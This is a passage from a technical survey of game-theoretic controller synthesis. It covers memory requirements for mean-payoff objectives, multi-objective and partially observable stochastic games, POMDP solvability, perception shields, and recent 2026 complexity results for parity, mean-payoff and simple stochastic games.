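For a task with a single average, Najib shows that finite memory is enough for every threshold below the best one that unlimited memory can guarantee. For a fixed game and task, the memory needed grows at most in proportion to the threshold's denominator. In the robot's game, a threshold of 1 − 1/b requires b − 1 memory values, so a threshold of 0.999999 requires 999,999 of them, although it can be written in a few digits.

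With these strategies, the robot visits its base infinitely often but very rarely. To average 0.999999, it has to stay away for about a million steps at a time, and the strategy that achieves 1 makes the gaps between visits grow without limit. If the visits matter, for example for maintenance, the specification should limit the time between them.

Randomising can replace most of the memory. If the robot leaves the site with probability 1/b at each step, it stays there for b steps on average. With probability 1, it earns a long-run average of b/(b + 1) and returns to the base infinitely often. *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (Dantam and Mayr, 2026) examines how far randomising can replace memory in turn-based stochastic games where the average must be strictly positive. Without an opponent, an optimal randomised strategy needs no memory, whereas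 a deterministic one may need exponentially many memory values. Against an opponent, a randomised strategy needs at most as many memory values as the parity condition has even numbers, and some games need that many. If the average only has to be at least 0, infinite memory may be necessary even without an opponent. The drawback of randomising is that the guarantee holds with probability 1 instead of on every play.

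With several averages, infinite memory can help even when there is no task. Suppose a machine earns 2 points per step, for product A in one mode and for product B in another, and switching modes takes a step that earns nothing. A finite-memory strategy eventually repeats a cycle. The two averages add up to less than 2 if the cycle includes switches, and one of them is 0 if it doesn't, so they cannot both be 1. A strategy that stays in each mode one step longer than the last time achieves an average of 1 for each product, because switches become rare and the time spent in the two modes evens out.

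### What it costs to check

The table shows how hard it is to check a formula, according to Najib. The last column is for a single coalition formula with no temporal condition.

| Coalition's memory | LTL task, one average | LTL task, several averages | Several averages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| finite | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | coNP-complete |
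| unlimited | 2EXPTIME-complete | open | coNP-complete |

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly, and coNP contains those whose "no" answers have such proofs. In the last column, a memoryless coalition's strategy is a short table that serves as the proof of a "yes". With more memory, the coalition's strategy may be huge, but the opponents still have a memoryless best reply, which is a short proof of a "no".

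In the middle two columns, adding averages makes the problem no harder than ATL\* in the worst case, wherever the answer is known. The automaton for the LTL condition can already be doubly exponential in size, which dominates the running time. Averages affect the running time more when the condition is simpler. A GR(1) condition with m assumptions and k guarantees needs only about m·k automaton states and three different numbers. For such a condition and one average, the running time is polynomial in the size of the game, the formula and the largest weight.

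A game with a single average and no task is an ordinary mean-payoff game. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) solve these games in polynomial time in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*. Soleymani and Farina (2026) report in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* that OpenAI has an algorithm that solves mean-payoff parity games in quasipolynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial.

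Nobody knows whether any algorithm can solve the case marked "open", which combines unlimited memory with a task. A strategy with finite memory produces a finite graph, and looking for negative cycles in that graph turns the problem into an energy game. *Generalized Mean-payoff and Energy Games* (2010) established this link for several averages without a task. A strategy with unlimited memory does not produce a finite graph, but *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (2012) showed that the problem with unlimited memory and no task is coNP-complete.

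In practice a controller has finite memory, so the open case is mainly of theoretical interest. *Automated synthesis of reliable and efficient systems through game theory* (Randour, 2012) works through the example of a robot lawnmower that must cut the grass infinitely often, never run out of battery or fuel, and take less than 10 time units per action on average. Its opponents are the weather and a cat. In sunshine the mower can cut slowly, which takes 10 time units and no energy, or fast, which takes 2 time units but may wake the cat. If the cat attacks, the mower leaves the grass uncut and returns to its base for a repair that takes 40 time units.

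The controller that Randour presents always mows slowly in sunshine, because the cat could interrupt every fast attempt. Under cloud it mows on battery or fuel if it has enough, and otherwise rests for 20 time units and refuels. If the weather is always cloudy, the mower alternates between resting for 20 time units and mowing for 5, an average of 12.5 per action. The limit of 10 therefore holds only if the average also counts the weather's moves. For specifications of this kind, a controller may need exponential memory, but if any finite controller works, one of at most exponential size does too.

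### Several goals when chance plays a part

In a stochastic game, a coalition may want to reach one target with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂. The answer is then a set of achievable pairs, with a Pareto curve as its edge, instead of a single value. Kwiatkowska (2016), in *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games*, describes a version of value iteration that computes such a set for each state:

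- Where the coalition chooses, it can achieve any pair that a successor offers, and by randomising also any mixture of these pairs.
- Where the opponent chooses, the coalition can count only on pairs that every successor offers.
- Where chance decides, the algorithm takes the average of the successors' sets, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a robot carries two parcels. At state r it has two routes, which deliver the parcels with probabilities (0.9, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.8). By choosing between them at random, it can achieve any pair on the line between these two. At an earlier state o, the opponent sends the robot either to r or to a state where it gets (0.5, 0.9). At o the robot can guarantee either (0.5, 0.6) or (0.3, 0.8), since it can achieve at least those probabilities from both successors. If the opponent chooses r, the robot has to take the first route with probability 1/3 to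 get (0.5, 0.6), but always take the second to get (0.3, 0.8). Its choice at r depends on which pair it is aiming for, so the strategy stores that pair as its memory.

There can be infinitely many pairs that a strategy may need to aim for. Kwiatkowska notes that there may be no strategy that achieves the best pairs exactly, and that strategies may need infinite memory even in stopping games, which end with probability 1 whatever the players do. PRISM-games therefore approximates the curve of best pairs to a chosen precision and returns a strategy whose results are close to the chosen point. A study of urban driving used such curves to weigh reaching a destination against avoiding accidents.

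This iteration does not work for long-run averages, because it covers only finitely many steps, and these do not affect the average. Other methods handle averages, some of them based on energy. *Perfect-Information Stochastic Games with Generalized Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2016) shows that checking what a coalition can guarantee for several averages at once is coNP-complete, as it is in games without chance.

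Much less is known about other goals. *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) reviews what is known about bounds on expected total rewards combined with "and" and "or". No algorithm can decide whether the coalition has a winning deterministic strategy, and it is an open question whether one can when strategies may randomise. Methods exist to approximate the Pareto curve for several reachability goals, and there is an exact decision method for total rewards in stopping games with two objectives.

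### Building a strategy from parts

Computing a Pareto curve takes a lot of computation, and the amount grows quickly with the size of the game. Compositional synthesis avoids solving one large game by giving each component of the system its own smaller game. The components interact through shared actions.

An assume-guarantee contract links components by guaranteeing that one achieves a property if its environment achieves another. Suppose component 1 guarantees to deliver power with a certain reliability, and component 2 guarantees to keep its lights on if it receives power that reliably. Running the two strategies side by side then keeps the lights on in the whole system. The algorithm Kwiatkowska describes computes a Pareto curve for each component, combines the curves into a set of guarantees that the whole system can achieve, and lets the user pick one. It then builds a strategy for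 each component that achieves its part of that guarantee. The method requires each component's controller to have full control over its own actions, so that no other component can block them.

Kwiatkowska reports an application to an aircraft's electrical network, where generators can fail and switches react with a delay. The network has physically separate parts that can pass power to one another, and each part is modelled as a separate game. The synthesised strategies trade off how long the power supply stays up against the failure rate.

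The combined curve may miss some guarantees that a strategy for the whole system could achieve. A contract also contains an "if", so the algorithm has to handle "or" as well as "and", which can make the games much harder.

### Goals that must be certain or merely possible

Graf and colleagues measure the effect of mixing "and" with "or" in games where the exact probabilities do not matter. Each requirement is to reach a set of states or to stay within one, either with probability 1 or with some positive probability.

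When each goal only has to hold with positive probability, a coalition that can achieve each one separately can achieve them all together. It picks one of the separate strategies at random at the start, so each goal keeps a positive probability. Separate strategies were not enough for the safe area and the point-scoring exit, because every play had to meet both goals.

The coalition can reach several targets with probability 1 if it can reach, with probability 1, a state in one target from which it can reach all the others with probability 1. The algorithm can therefore handle the targets one at a time. Graf and colleagues prove that games with any "and" combination of certain and possible goals are determined, and that finding the winner is PSPACE-complete. The same holds for "or" combinations.

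An objective that mixes "and" with "or" can leave both players without a winning strategy. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether the robot or its opponent moves, and whoever moves presses a red or a green button. The robot wins if red is possible for both players or impossible for both. If the robot's strategy ever presses red, the opponent can always press green. If it never does, the opponent can press red. So the robot has no winning strategy, and by the same argument neither does the opponent. Randomising does not help, because the winning condition depends only on whether each player's probability of pressing red is zero or positive. The problem is NEXPTIME-hard for such mixtures, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers have proofs checkable in exponential time.

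Contracts can fall on either side of this line. The contract "if the environment achieves A with probability 1, the component achieves B with probability 1" holds if A has probability below 1 or B has probability 1. This is a single "or", so PSPACE is enough. A component that must satisfy several contracts needs an "and" of such conditions, which is a mixture. If each assumption has the form "never enter these states", it fails when there is a positive probability of entering them, and Graf and colleagues prove that mixtures of this kind are still decidable, in NEXPTIME. If an assumption has the form "eventually reach these states", it fails when there is a positive probability of avoiding them forever, and it is an open question whether mixtures that include such goals are decidable.

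## What can be guaranteed when agents cannot see the whole state?

The strategies so far could use the whole state of the game, but real agents see less. A robot's camera cannot see around corners, and a network's defender may not know which computers an attacker controls. Models of this limit give each agent an observation function, which maps every state to what the agent sees there. An observation-based strategy must choose the same action after any two histories that look the same to the agent.

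Suppose an opponent secretly sets a trap behind one of two doors, and a robot must then open one of them. The two possible states, "trap on the left" and "trap on the right", look the same to the robot. It could win in either state by opening the door without the trap, but an observation-based strategy has to treat both states alike, so every deterministic strategy loses in one of them. A robot that chooses by tossing a fair coin avoids the trap with probability 1/2 in either state. No strategy can guarantee more, because the opponent can also toss a coin to place the trap. Simultaneous moves are a special case of partial observation, since each agent acts without seeing the other's choice.

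A coalition formula such as ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F through can be read in at least two ways here. When the trap is on the left, "open the right door" is an observation-based strategy that wins. On one reading this makes the formula true, although the robot cannot know that it should pick this strategy. A stricter reading requires a single strategy that wins from every state the robot cannot tell apart from the current one, which makes the formula false.

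### Keeping track of the possible states

A robot that cannot see the state can still work out which states are possible. Let K be the set of states that fit everything it has observed. After an action a and an observation o, the new set contains every state with observation o that a can lead to from some state in K. The robot always knows K, so the subset construction uses these sets as the states of a new game with perfect information, where the robot chooses actions and the opponent chooses among the possible observations. The robot stays safe if K never contains a hazard. If plays remain at the goal once they reach it, the robot is certain to have arrived when K contains only goal states. The attractor methods then apply to the new game, and the resulting controller uses K as its memory.

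A robot can sometimes win without ever finding out where it is. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot flies towards a wall with openings at heights 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. A single beacon reports the robot's height with an error of exactly 1, but the robot does not know whether the reading is too high or too low. If the reading is 4, the true height is 3 or 5. The robot descends by 2.5, which puts it at 0.5 or 2.5, and both heights are inside an opening.

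A game with n states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 sets of possible states. For an intruder who could be in any of 30 rooms, that is more than a billion. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) gives an algorithm that avoids listing them all. If the robot can win knowing only that the state is in K, the same strategy wins from every subset of K, so the algorithm stores only the winning sets that are not contained in a larger winning set. In the two-door example, these are the two single-state sets, because the robot cannot be certain of winning when both states are possible. This can greatly reduce the number of sets stored, but the paper also proves matching lower bounds, so the worst case remains exponential.

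When heights are real numbers, there may be infinitely many sets of possible states. Pan and colleagues' program, Verena, looks for a few memory variables and a formula that links their values to the possible states. In the example, one variable w is enough. It starts as the beacon's reading and changes with each of the robot's moves, and the true height is always w − 1 or w + 1. The formula must include every possible state, but it may also include impossible ones. Including every height between w − 1 and w + 1 would be correct but useless, because the robot would hit the wall at some of those heights. Using the variables and formula, Verena then solves an ordinary safety game over the memory values. It solved 29 of 30 benchmarks, including drone, lander and network congestion problems, by finding a strategy or proving that none exists. The median time was 15.6 seconds.

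### Teammates who see different things

The subset construction does not work for a coalition whose members see different things. Merging them into one player would let each act on what only the others have seen. Keeping a separate set of possible states for each agent is not enough either, because the right action for agent 1 depends on what agent 2 will do, which depends on what agent 2 considers possible, including what agent 1 might consider possible, and so on.

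Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1990 that no algorithm can solve distributed synthesis in general. This problem asks for several programs that together satisfy an LTL formula, each reading only some of the inputs. According to *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017), it is already undecidable for two processes with different inputs. Model checking ATL is also undecidable when agents have imperfect information and perfect recall, meaning that they remember everything they have observed. Alur and colleagues announced this result based on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis, and Dima and Ţiplea published a proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

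The proof builds a game that a team can win only by simulating a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape. The team, agents 1 and 2, must keep the label "ok" true forever against agent 3. Agent 3's choices select one of many plays, each of which follows either a single tape cell or a separator between two neighbouring cells. The teammates cannot fully tell these plays apart.

1. In the play for the cell under the head, "ok" stays true only if agent 1 announces the step.
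2. The play for the separator to the right looks the same to agent 1, so agent 1 has to make the same announcement there.
3. In the separator's play, agent 2 now has to announce the step.
4. The play for the next cell looks the same to agent 2, so agent 2 has to announce the step there too. That cell then records the arrival of the head.

A wrong announcement leads to an error state, so the plays together encode the tape's contents after each step. The team can keep "ok" true forever exactly when the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every machine. The teammates never exchange messages during a play. Information carries over from one possible play to another only because an agent must act the same way in plays it cannot distinguish.

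### Restrictions that restore decidability

The simulation needs a long chain of plays in which each play looks the same as the next to one of the agents, alternating between agent 1 and agent 2. Suppose information is hierarchical, so that agent 1 sees everything agent 2 sees. Two plays that look the same to agent 1 then also look the same to agent 2, so agent 2 cannot tell any plays in the chain apart and cannot act differently from one cell to the next.

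*Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) states the general rule that distributed synthesis is decidable if the processes can be ordered by how much information they have about the inputs, and undecidable if there is an "information fork", a pair of processes that each have information the other lacks. If all processes must also run the same program, the problem can be undecidable even without a fork. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall*, extended decidability under hierarchical observation to ATL\*. *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (2015) shows that games can be solvable even if the hierarchy changes or lapses from time to time.

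If everyone sees every action and the next state depends only on the current state and the actions, then only the starting state can remain hidden, as in a card game where the deal is secret but every bet is open. There are finitely many starting states, so an algorithm can track where the game would now be from each one and which ones each agent can rule out. This gives a finite game with perfect information.

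If each agent has a fixed number of memory values, there are finitely many deterministic strategies, and an algorithm can check them one by one. Bounded synthesis instead turns the search for programs of a fixed size into a system of logical constraints. Raising the size step by step eventually finds a finite-memory solution if there is one, but never ends if there is none. A similar restriction is to allow only natural strategies, which must have a short description.

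Some undecidability results also depend on the assumption that processes share nothing when they interact. In *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (2012), processes work at their own pace and exchange everything they know whenever they synchronise. Synthesis is then decidable for some tree-shaped systems, such as a server with several clients, for which it is undecidable in Pnueli and Rosner's setting.

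### One agent and chance

Chance makes the problem hard even for a single agent without opponents. The standard model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which an agent acts, chance determines the next state and the agent receives an observation. Instead of a set of possible states, the agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state. If T(o, t | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state t with observation o, the new belief is

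b′(t) = Σₛ b(s) · T(o, t | s, a) / c,

where c is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the robot at the two doors has a sensor that points to the trapped door with probability 4/5 and to the other door otherwise. If the robot starts with a belief of 1/2 for each door, one reading raises its belief that the indicated door is trapped to 0.8, and a second reading that agrees raises it to 16/17, or about 0.94. If the robot keeps taking readings until the sensor has pointed to one door k more times than the other, then opens the other door, it avoids the trap with probability 4ᵏ/(4ᵏ + 1), whichever door the opponent trapped. This probability is more than 0.999 for k = 5. The value is therefore 1, but no strategy attains it, because the robot has to stop taking readings at some point and open a door.

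An algorithm can decide whether some strategy for a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) reaches the target with probability exactly 1, because the answer depends only on which states are possible, not on their exact probabilities. However, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can approximate the value, meaning the supremum over all strategies of the probability of reaching the target, for every POMDP. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) summarises what is known.

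| What the agent wants | What an algorithm can compute |
|---|---|
| reach a target with probability 1 | whether a strategy exists |
| reach a target with the highest probability | no approximation, even to within 1/3 |
| stay safe with the highest probability | the value to any precision |
| collect rewards over a fixed number of steps | whether a given total is achievable (PSPACE-complete) |
| collect rewards that shrink by a constant factor per step | the value to any precision |

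When the goal is to reach a target, lower estimates still rise to the value, as in games with full observation. However, no correction for loops can make the upper estimates fall to the value in every POMDP, because that would give an algorithm for approximating the value, and no such algorithm exists. The model checkers PRISM and Storm compute valid upper and lower bounds for POMDPs, but the bounds may never meet.

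*What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) points out that threshold questions remain undecidable when the agent can use only finite memory but the amount has no limit, because finite memory is enough for reaching a target anyway.

Some of these problems become solvable when there are limits on how the agent can lose information. Fijalkow and colleagues consider POMDPs in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Once the agent knows the state, it always knows it, and the number of possible states never grows. The two doors with the sensor are an example, because the trap does not move. For this class, they give the first algorithm that approximates the probability of reaching a target to any precision. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) instead requires that the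 agent almost surely learns the exact state at some point. For two such classes, it shows how to decide whether a strategy satisfies a temporal objective with probability 1.

Other methods look for a strategy with a guaranteed lower bound rather than the best one. Suppose an agent can win with probability 1 when it knows only that the state is in a set W. If its belief gives W a probability of 0.9, it wins with probability at least 0.9 by acting as if the state were in W. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) uses such sets to construct strategies for LTL objectives. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) starts from a strategy found by sampling, learns a finite-state controller that reproduces it and verifies the controller with a model checker. This works if the sampled strategy has a finite-state description.

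### Upper and lower bounds over beliefs

An agent facing an opponent may also need beliefs about the opponent's beliefs. One-sided games avoid this by assuming that the opponent sees everything, including what the agent observes, so the opponent can work out the agent's belief. A strategy that works against a fully informed opponent also works against a less informed one, so the assumption is safe. Attack–defence games on computer networks are often one-sided.

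The algorithms adapt a method for POMDPs called heuristic search value iteration, or HSVI, which usually relies on discounting, so that later rewards count for less. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of every belief:

- For the lower bound, it stores a list of strategies with the payoff that each guarantees from each state. The bound at a belief is the best weighted average of these payoffs.
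- For the upper bound, it stores a list of beliefs with a number that the value there cannot exceed. The value is a convex function of the belief, so it cannot lie above a straight line between two stored points.

In the two-door example, suppose the reward for getting through is 1 and shrinks by 5% with every reading. The algorithm starts with an upper bound of 1 everywhere. At the belief 1/2, opening a door at once gives an expected reward of 0.5, and taking one reading first gives 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Any strategy that takes a reading loses at least 5%, so the value lies between 0.76 and 0.95. The algorithm then moves to 0.8, a belief that the reading may lead to, improves both bounds there, and uses them to update the bounds at 1/2 to 0.80 and 0.88. The exact value is about 0.81, which the robot achieves by taking readings until one door is ahead by two readings.

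In a game, every update involves a linear program, because the opponent also chooses an action and may choose a different one in each hidden state. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to agents that perceive a continuous environment through a neural network. The network sorts positions into a few classes, which divides the environment into regions with straight edges. The algorithm computes these regions exactly and uses them instead of a grid.

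In one of their games, a pursuer chases an evader in a square. A network tells the pursuer which of nine cells it is in, but the pursuer cannot see the evader. Each capture earns 100 points, and rewards shrink by 30% per step. The bounds on the value started at 0 and 333, narrowed to 5.07 and 9.18 after 15 minutes, and reached 5.28 and 6.63 after two hours. With two pursuers, the bounds were 14 and 40 after two hours. In a second game, a car uses a network to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. From some starting points, the network recognised the pedestrian's intention so late that the algorithm found no strategy that always avoided a crash.

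Some methods also handle games in which both sides have partial information. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) presents the first HSVI-type solver that provably comes within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time.

### When the error rates of perception are uncertain

Yan and colleagues treat the network as a known function of the position. But a camera's image also depends on light and weather, so one has to estimate from labelled data how often the network reports o when the true state is s. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses an interval for each of these rates, which turns the belief into a range of beliefs.

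In their example, the belief in state 1 of two states lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network now reports o, which has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new belief in state 1 is

0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest, from the opposite ends of the intervals, is about 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the agent can count on a probability of 0.54 that it is safe. With more states, the exact range becomes too complicated to track, so the method uses linear programs to compute a simpler range that contains it.

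Scarbro and Mangal use these ranges in a shield, a filter that blocks a controller's action unless its probability of being safe is at least a threshold β throughout the range. If safe actions always keep the system safe for the next step, it stays safe for H steps with probability at least βᴴ, provided the intervals contain the true rates. This bound falls quickly as H grows, reaching 0.36 after 20 steps for β = 0.95.

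The range-based shield was tested on a simulated aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera, with error rates from real perception data. Over 20 steps, 25.5% of runs became unsafe and 21.5% got stuck because the shield blocked every action. With a shield that used a single belief based on the estimated rates, 35.5% of runs became unsafe and 15.5% got stuck. An earlier type of shield ignores probabilities and tracks only the set of possible states, as the subset construction does. It blocked almost every run from the start, because no set of states allowed it to guarantee safety. The range-based shield was practical for models with 16 and 50 states, but not for those with 82 and 344.

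## How hard are these games to solve, and what limits their size in practice?

The time needed to compute a strategy depends on the number of states in the model and on how fast the work grows with that number. Whether the main turn-based games could be solved in polynomial time was an open problem for decades, until results published in October and November 2026 showed that they can be. In practice, the main limit is the number of states, which multiplies with every agent added.

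### Short proofs for both answers

Most of the theory concerns parity games, mean-payoff games and simple stochastic games. Simple stochastic games are turn-based games with chance in which one side tries to reach a goal, as in the robot's game with the stairs and the corridor. In all three kinds of game, both sides have optimal memoryless strategies, which list one action per state.

A strategy this short can serve as a proof. The strategy "always take the stairs" proves that the robot can guarantee 0.7 at s0. Once that strategy is fixed, only the opponent has choices left, and a linear program finds the opponent's best reply in polynomial time. Similarly, the opponent's strategy "always send the robot back" proves that the robot cannot guarantee 0.8, because the robot's best reply to it succeeds with probability 0.7. In a mean-payoff game, the check is to find the reachable cycle with the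 lowest or highest average, which is also fast.

The question "can the coalition guarantee at least v?" therefore has a short proof whether the answer is yes or no, which puts it in both NP and coNP. If it were NP-complete, the two classes would be equal, and few researchers believe they are. But a short proof may still be hard to find. Primality testing was also known to be in both classes, but had no known deterministic polynomial-time algorithm until 2002.

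### Parity games in quasipolynomial time

*Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* (Calude, Jain and colleagues, 2017) gave an algorithm that solves a parity game with n states labelled with m different numbers in about n^(log m + 6) steps. The best earlier bound was n^O(√n).

The algorithm follows a play until it contains a loop whose largest number is even. If the opponent can win, it has a memoryless strategy that never allows such a loop, so seeing one proves that the opponent was not using such a strategy. Remembering every visited state would take too much memory, so the algorithm keeps a rougher record. An even chain is a series of moments in the play where the largest number seen from each moment to the next is even. An even chain with more moments than the game has states must visit some state twice, and the largest number between those visits is even.

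The record holds at most one chain of each length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and for each chain it stores only the largest number seen since the chain's last moment. Two consecutive chains of length 4 can merge into one of length 8, much as digits carry in binary addition. The record needs only about a dozen entries for a game with 1,000 states. The algorithm pairs each state with each possible record and solves the result as a reachability game, in which the robot has to complete a chain longer than n.

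The table compares four growth rates, leaving out constant factors.

| States n | n³ (polynomial) | n^(log₂ n) (quasipolynomial) | n^(√n) | 2ⁿ (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 2,100 | 1,450 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 10⁶ | 2 × 10¹³ | 10²⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 10⁹ | 8 × 10²⁹ | 10⁹⁵ | 10³⁰¹ |

Quasipolynomial growth is far closer to polynomial than to exponential, but 10²⁹ steps are still too many to run. This is less of a problem in synthesis, where m is often small, because the running time is polynomial for any fixed m. A GR(1) specification, for example, needs only three numbers.

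### From parity to averages

A parity game can be turned into a mean-payoff game by giving every state with number p the weight (−n)^p, where n is the number of states. In a game with ten states, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 become −10, 100, −1,000 and 10,000. A loop without repeated states has at most n states, so the weights of its smaller numbers can never cancel the weight of its largest. The loop's sum is positive exactly when its largest number is even, and the robot wins the parity game if it can keep the average weight above 0.

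Very large weights made mean-payoff games difficult to solve. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) summarises the earlier work, in which the fastest algorithms were of two kinds. Some took time proportional to the size of the weights, so a weight of a million took a million units of work, even though it can be written in 20 binary digits. The others were randomised and subexponential. The quasipolynomial methods for parity games did not seem to carry over to mean-payoff games.

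That changed on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems (Fortnow, 2026, *Open No More*). *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to part of the release, lists quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. The one for stochastic mean-payoff games finds the states of non-negative value in 2^O((log L)²) steps, where L is the length of the input. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 42% of the results in the release came with a complete proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Soleymani and Farina independently reported a quasipolynomial algorithm for simple stochastic games in the same month.

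### A search box that shrinks

Soleymani and Farina add a tiny discount to the value equations, so that a payoff counts for slightly less with every step. This solves the problem with loops, since looping forever is now worth 0 and the equations have only one solution. Applying the equations to two different sets of estimates also brings them closer together. But the discount has to be tiny to leave the answer almost unchanged, so each round of value iteration may bring the estimates only slightly closer, and the number of rounds can be exponential.

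Their algorithm searches for the solution in a box with one axis for each state. The box starts with sides of length 1 and always contains the true values. In each round, the algorithm moves one of the two faces on every axis inwards by an eighth of the side, so it must determine which face can move without excluding the true value. The bottom face must stay if the true value lies in the lowest eighth, and the top face must stay if it lies in the highest eighth. Otherwise, either face can move.

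In the robot's game, s0 has a value of about 0.7. Its range starts as 0 to 1, and the algorithm can lower the top to 0.875 and then to 0.766. The value now lies in the highest eighth of the range, which begins at 0.67, so the algorithm has to raise the bottom to 0.096 instead. In any game, 52 rounds make every range narrower than 0.001. Value iteration needed about 34,500 rounds to reach the same precision in the earlier example of a robot that arrives or breaks down with probability 0.0001 per move.

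The algorithm spends most of its time finding which face may move. It splits the states into two halves and solves a smaller problem for each, with the other half's values fixed at the centre of the box. Combining the answers identifies the right face only when the true value is extremely close to a face, so the algorithm takes a majority vote over many such answers, a technique from machine learning called boosting. Each smaller problem splits in two again, so with 1,000 states the calls nest about ten levels deep. The repeated calls at each level make the total running time quasipolynomial.

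The values in a simple stochastic game are fractions with bounded denominators, so a precise enough estimate determines them exactly. The only property of the game that the method uses is that applying the equations to two estimates never moves them further apart, so it also approximates the values of Shapley's discounted games, in which the players move simultaneously.

### Polynomial time

In November 2026 Lu and colleagues gave an algorithm for mean-payoff games with k random positions, which are states where chance picks the next move. They proved that it computes the exact value of every state and an optimal memoryless strategy for each player in N^O(2^k) arithmetic operations, where N measures the number of states and edges. Games without chance (k = 0) therefore take polynomial time. So do parity games, because a parity game with n states becomes a mean-payoff game when each priority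 p is replaced by the weight (−n)^p. For every fixed k the algorithm is also strongly polynomial, which means that the number of operations does not grow with the number of digits in the weights.

For games without chance, the algorithm keeps one strategy for each side. The coalition's strategy guarantees a lower bound on the value, and the opponent's guarantees an upper bound. Strategy iteration can cycle if it improves the two strategies in turn. This algorithm instead uses one shared computation to propose new actions for both sides, and changes an action only where that improves the player's own guarantee. Each round at least halves the largest gap between the bounds.

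The algorithm replaces a random position with an end state that has an unknown payoff x, then searches for the x that equals the average value of the position's successors. Each comparison in this search may require solving another game with one fewer random position, so every random position roughly squares the running time. Ten random positions therefore multiply the exponent of the running time by about a thousand.

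A lemma in the same paper removes the dependence on k but gives up strong polynomiality. It gives a way to approximate the solution of any system of equations that never moves two estimates further apart, in time polynomial in the number of unknowns and the number of digits required. Soleymani and Farina had pointed out in October that such a method would solve simple stochastic games in polynomial time, and, through known reductions, stochastic parity and mean-payoff games too. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games with perfect information among that month's results. A November 2025 preprint had already announced a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, but eleven months later Soleymani and Farina described the best known algorithms for those games as quasipolynomial.

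Lu and colleagues adapt a construction from OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, published on 24 November. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls linear programming's complexity one of the two big open questions in optimisation that OpenAI resolved that week. The construction is far too slow to run. The proven bound on its number of search steps grows with the 60th power of the number of unknowns, which gives 10⁶⁰ for a game with ten states. The polynomial-time result settles the theoretical question, but value iteration and strategy iteration remain the practical methods despite their exponential worst cases.

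One explanation for their good performance is that hard cases need finely tuned weights. Soleymani and Farina mention two recent independent papers whose algorithms solve mean-payoff games without chance in polynomial time on average after small random changes to the weights.

### Knowing the value without knowing the strategy

In games where the objective is to reach a goal, a short computation turns known values into a strategy. For mean-payoff games, Dorfman and Zwick proved in October 2026 that finding optimal strategies when every value is known is as hard, up to a polynomial factor, as solving the game from scratch.

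Suppose a robot can rest at its base, which earns 0 points per step, or go round a loop that passes through a gate. The gatekeeper can charge it 1 point each time or let it through for free. The robot can guarantee an average of 0 by resting and can never earn more, so the base and the gate both have value 0. Comparing these values doesn't show that resting is better, but if the robot keeps going round the loop, the gatekeeper can charge it every time.

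In a game this small one can see the right choice at a glance, but in a large game the task is to find out which loops the opponent can force, and that is the original problem. Dorfman and Zwick make this precise by turning any game into one whose values are known in advance:

1. They change the game so that every state has the same unknown value μ, the highest value in the original.
2. They build a second game in which every state has the value −μ.
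3. They combine the two into a game whose values are the average, (μ − μ)/2 = 0.

The values of the combined game are known without solving it. Recovering strategies from values is therefore as hard as solving the original game, because a polynomial number of calls to a program that does this would solve that game.

Knowing an optimal strategy for the opponent does not help either, because a best reply to it need not be optimal. In the example, a gatekeeper who never charges plays optimally, since the robot still cannot get more than 0. Going round is as good a reply to this gatekeeper as resting, but it fails against one who charges.

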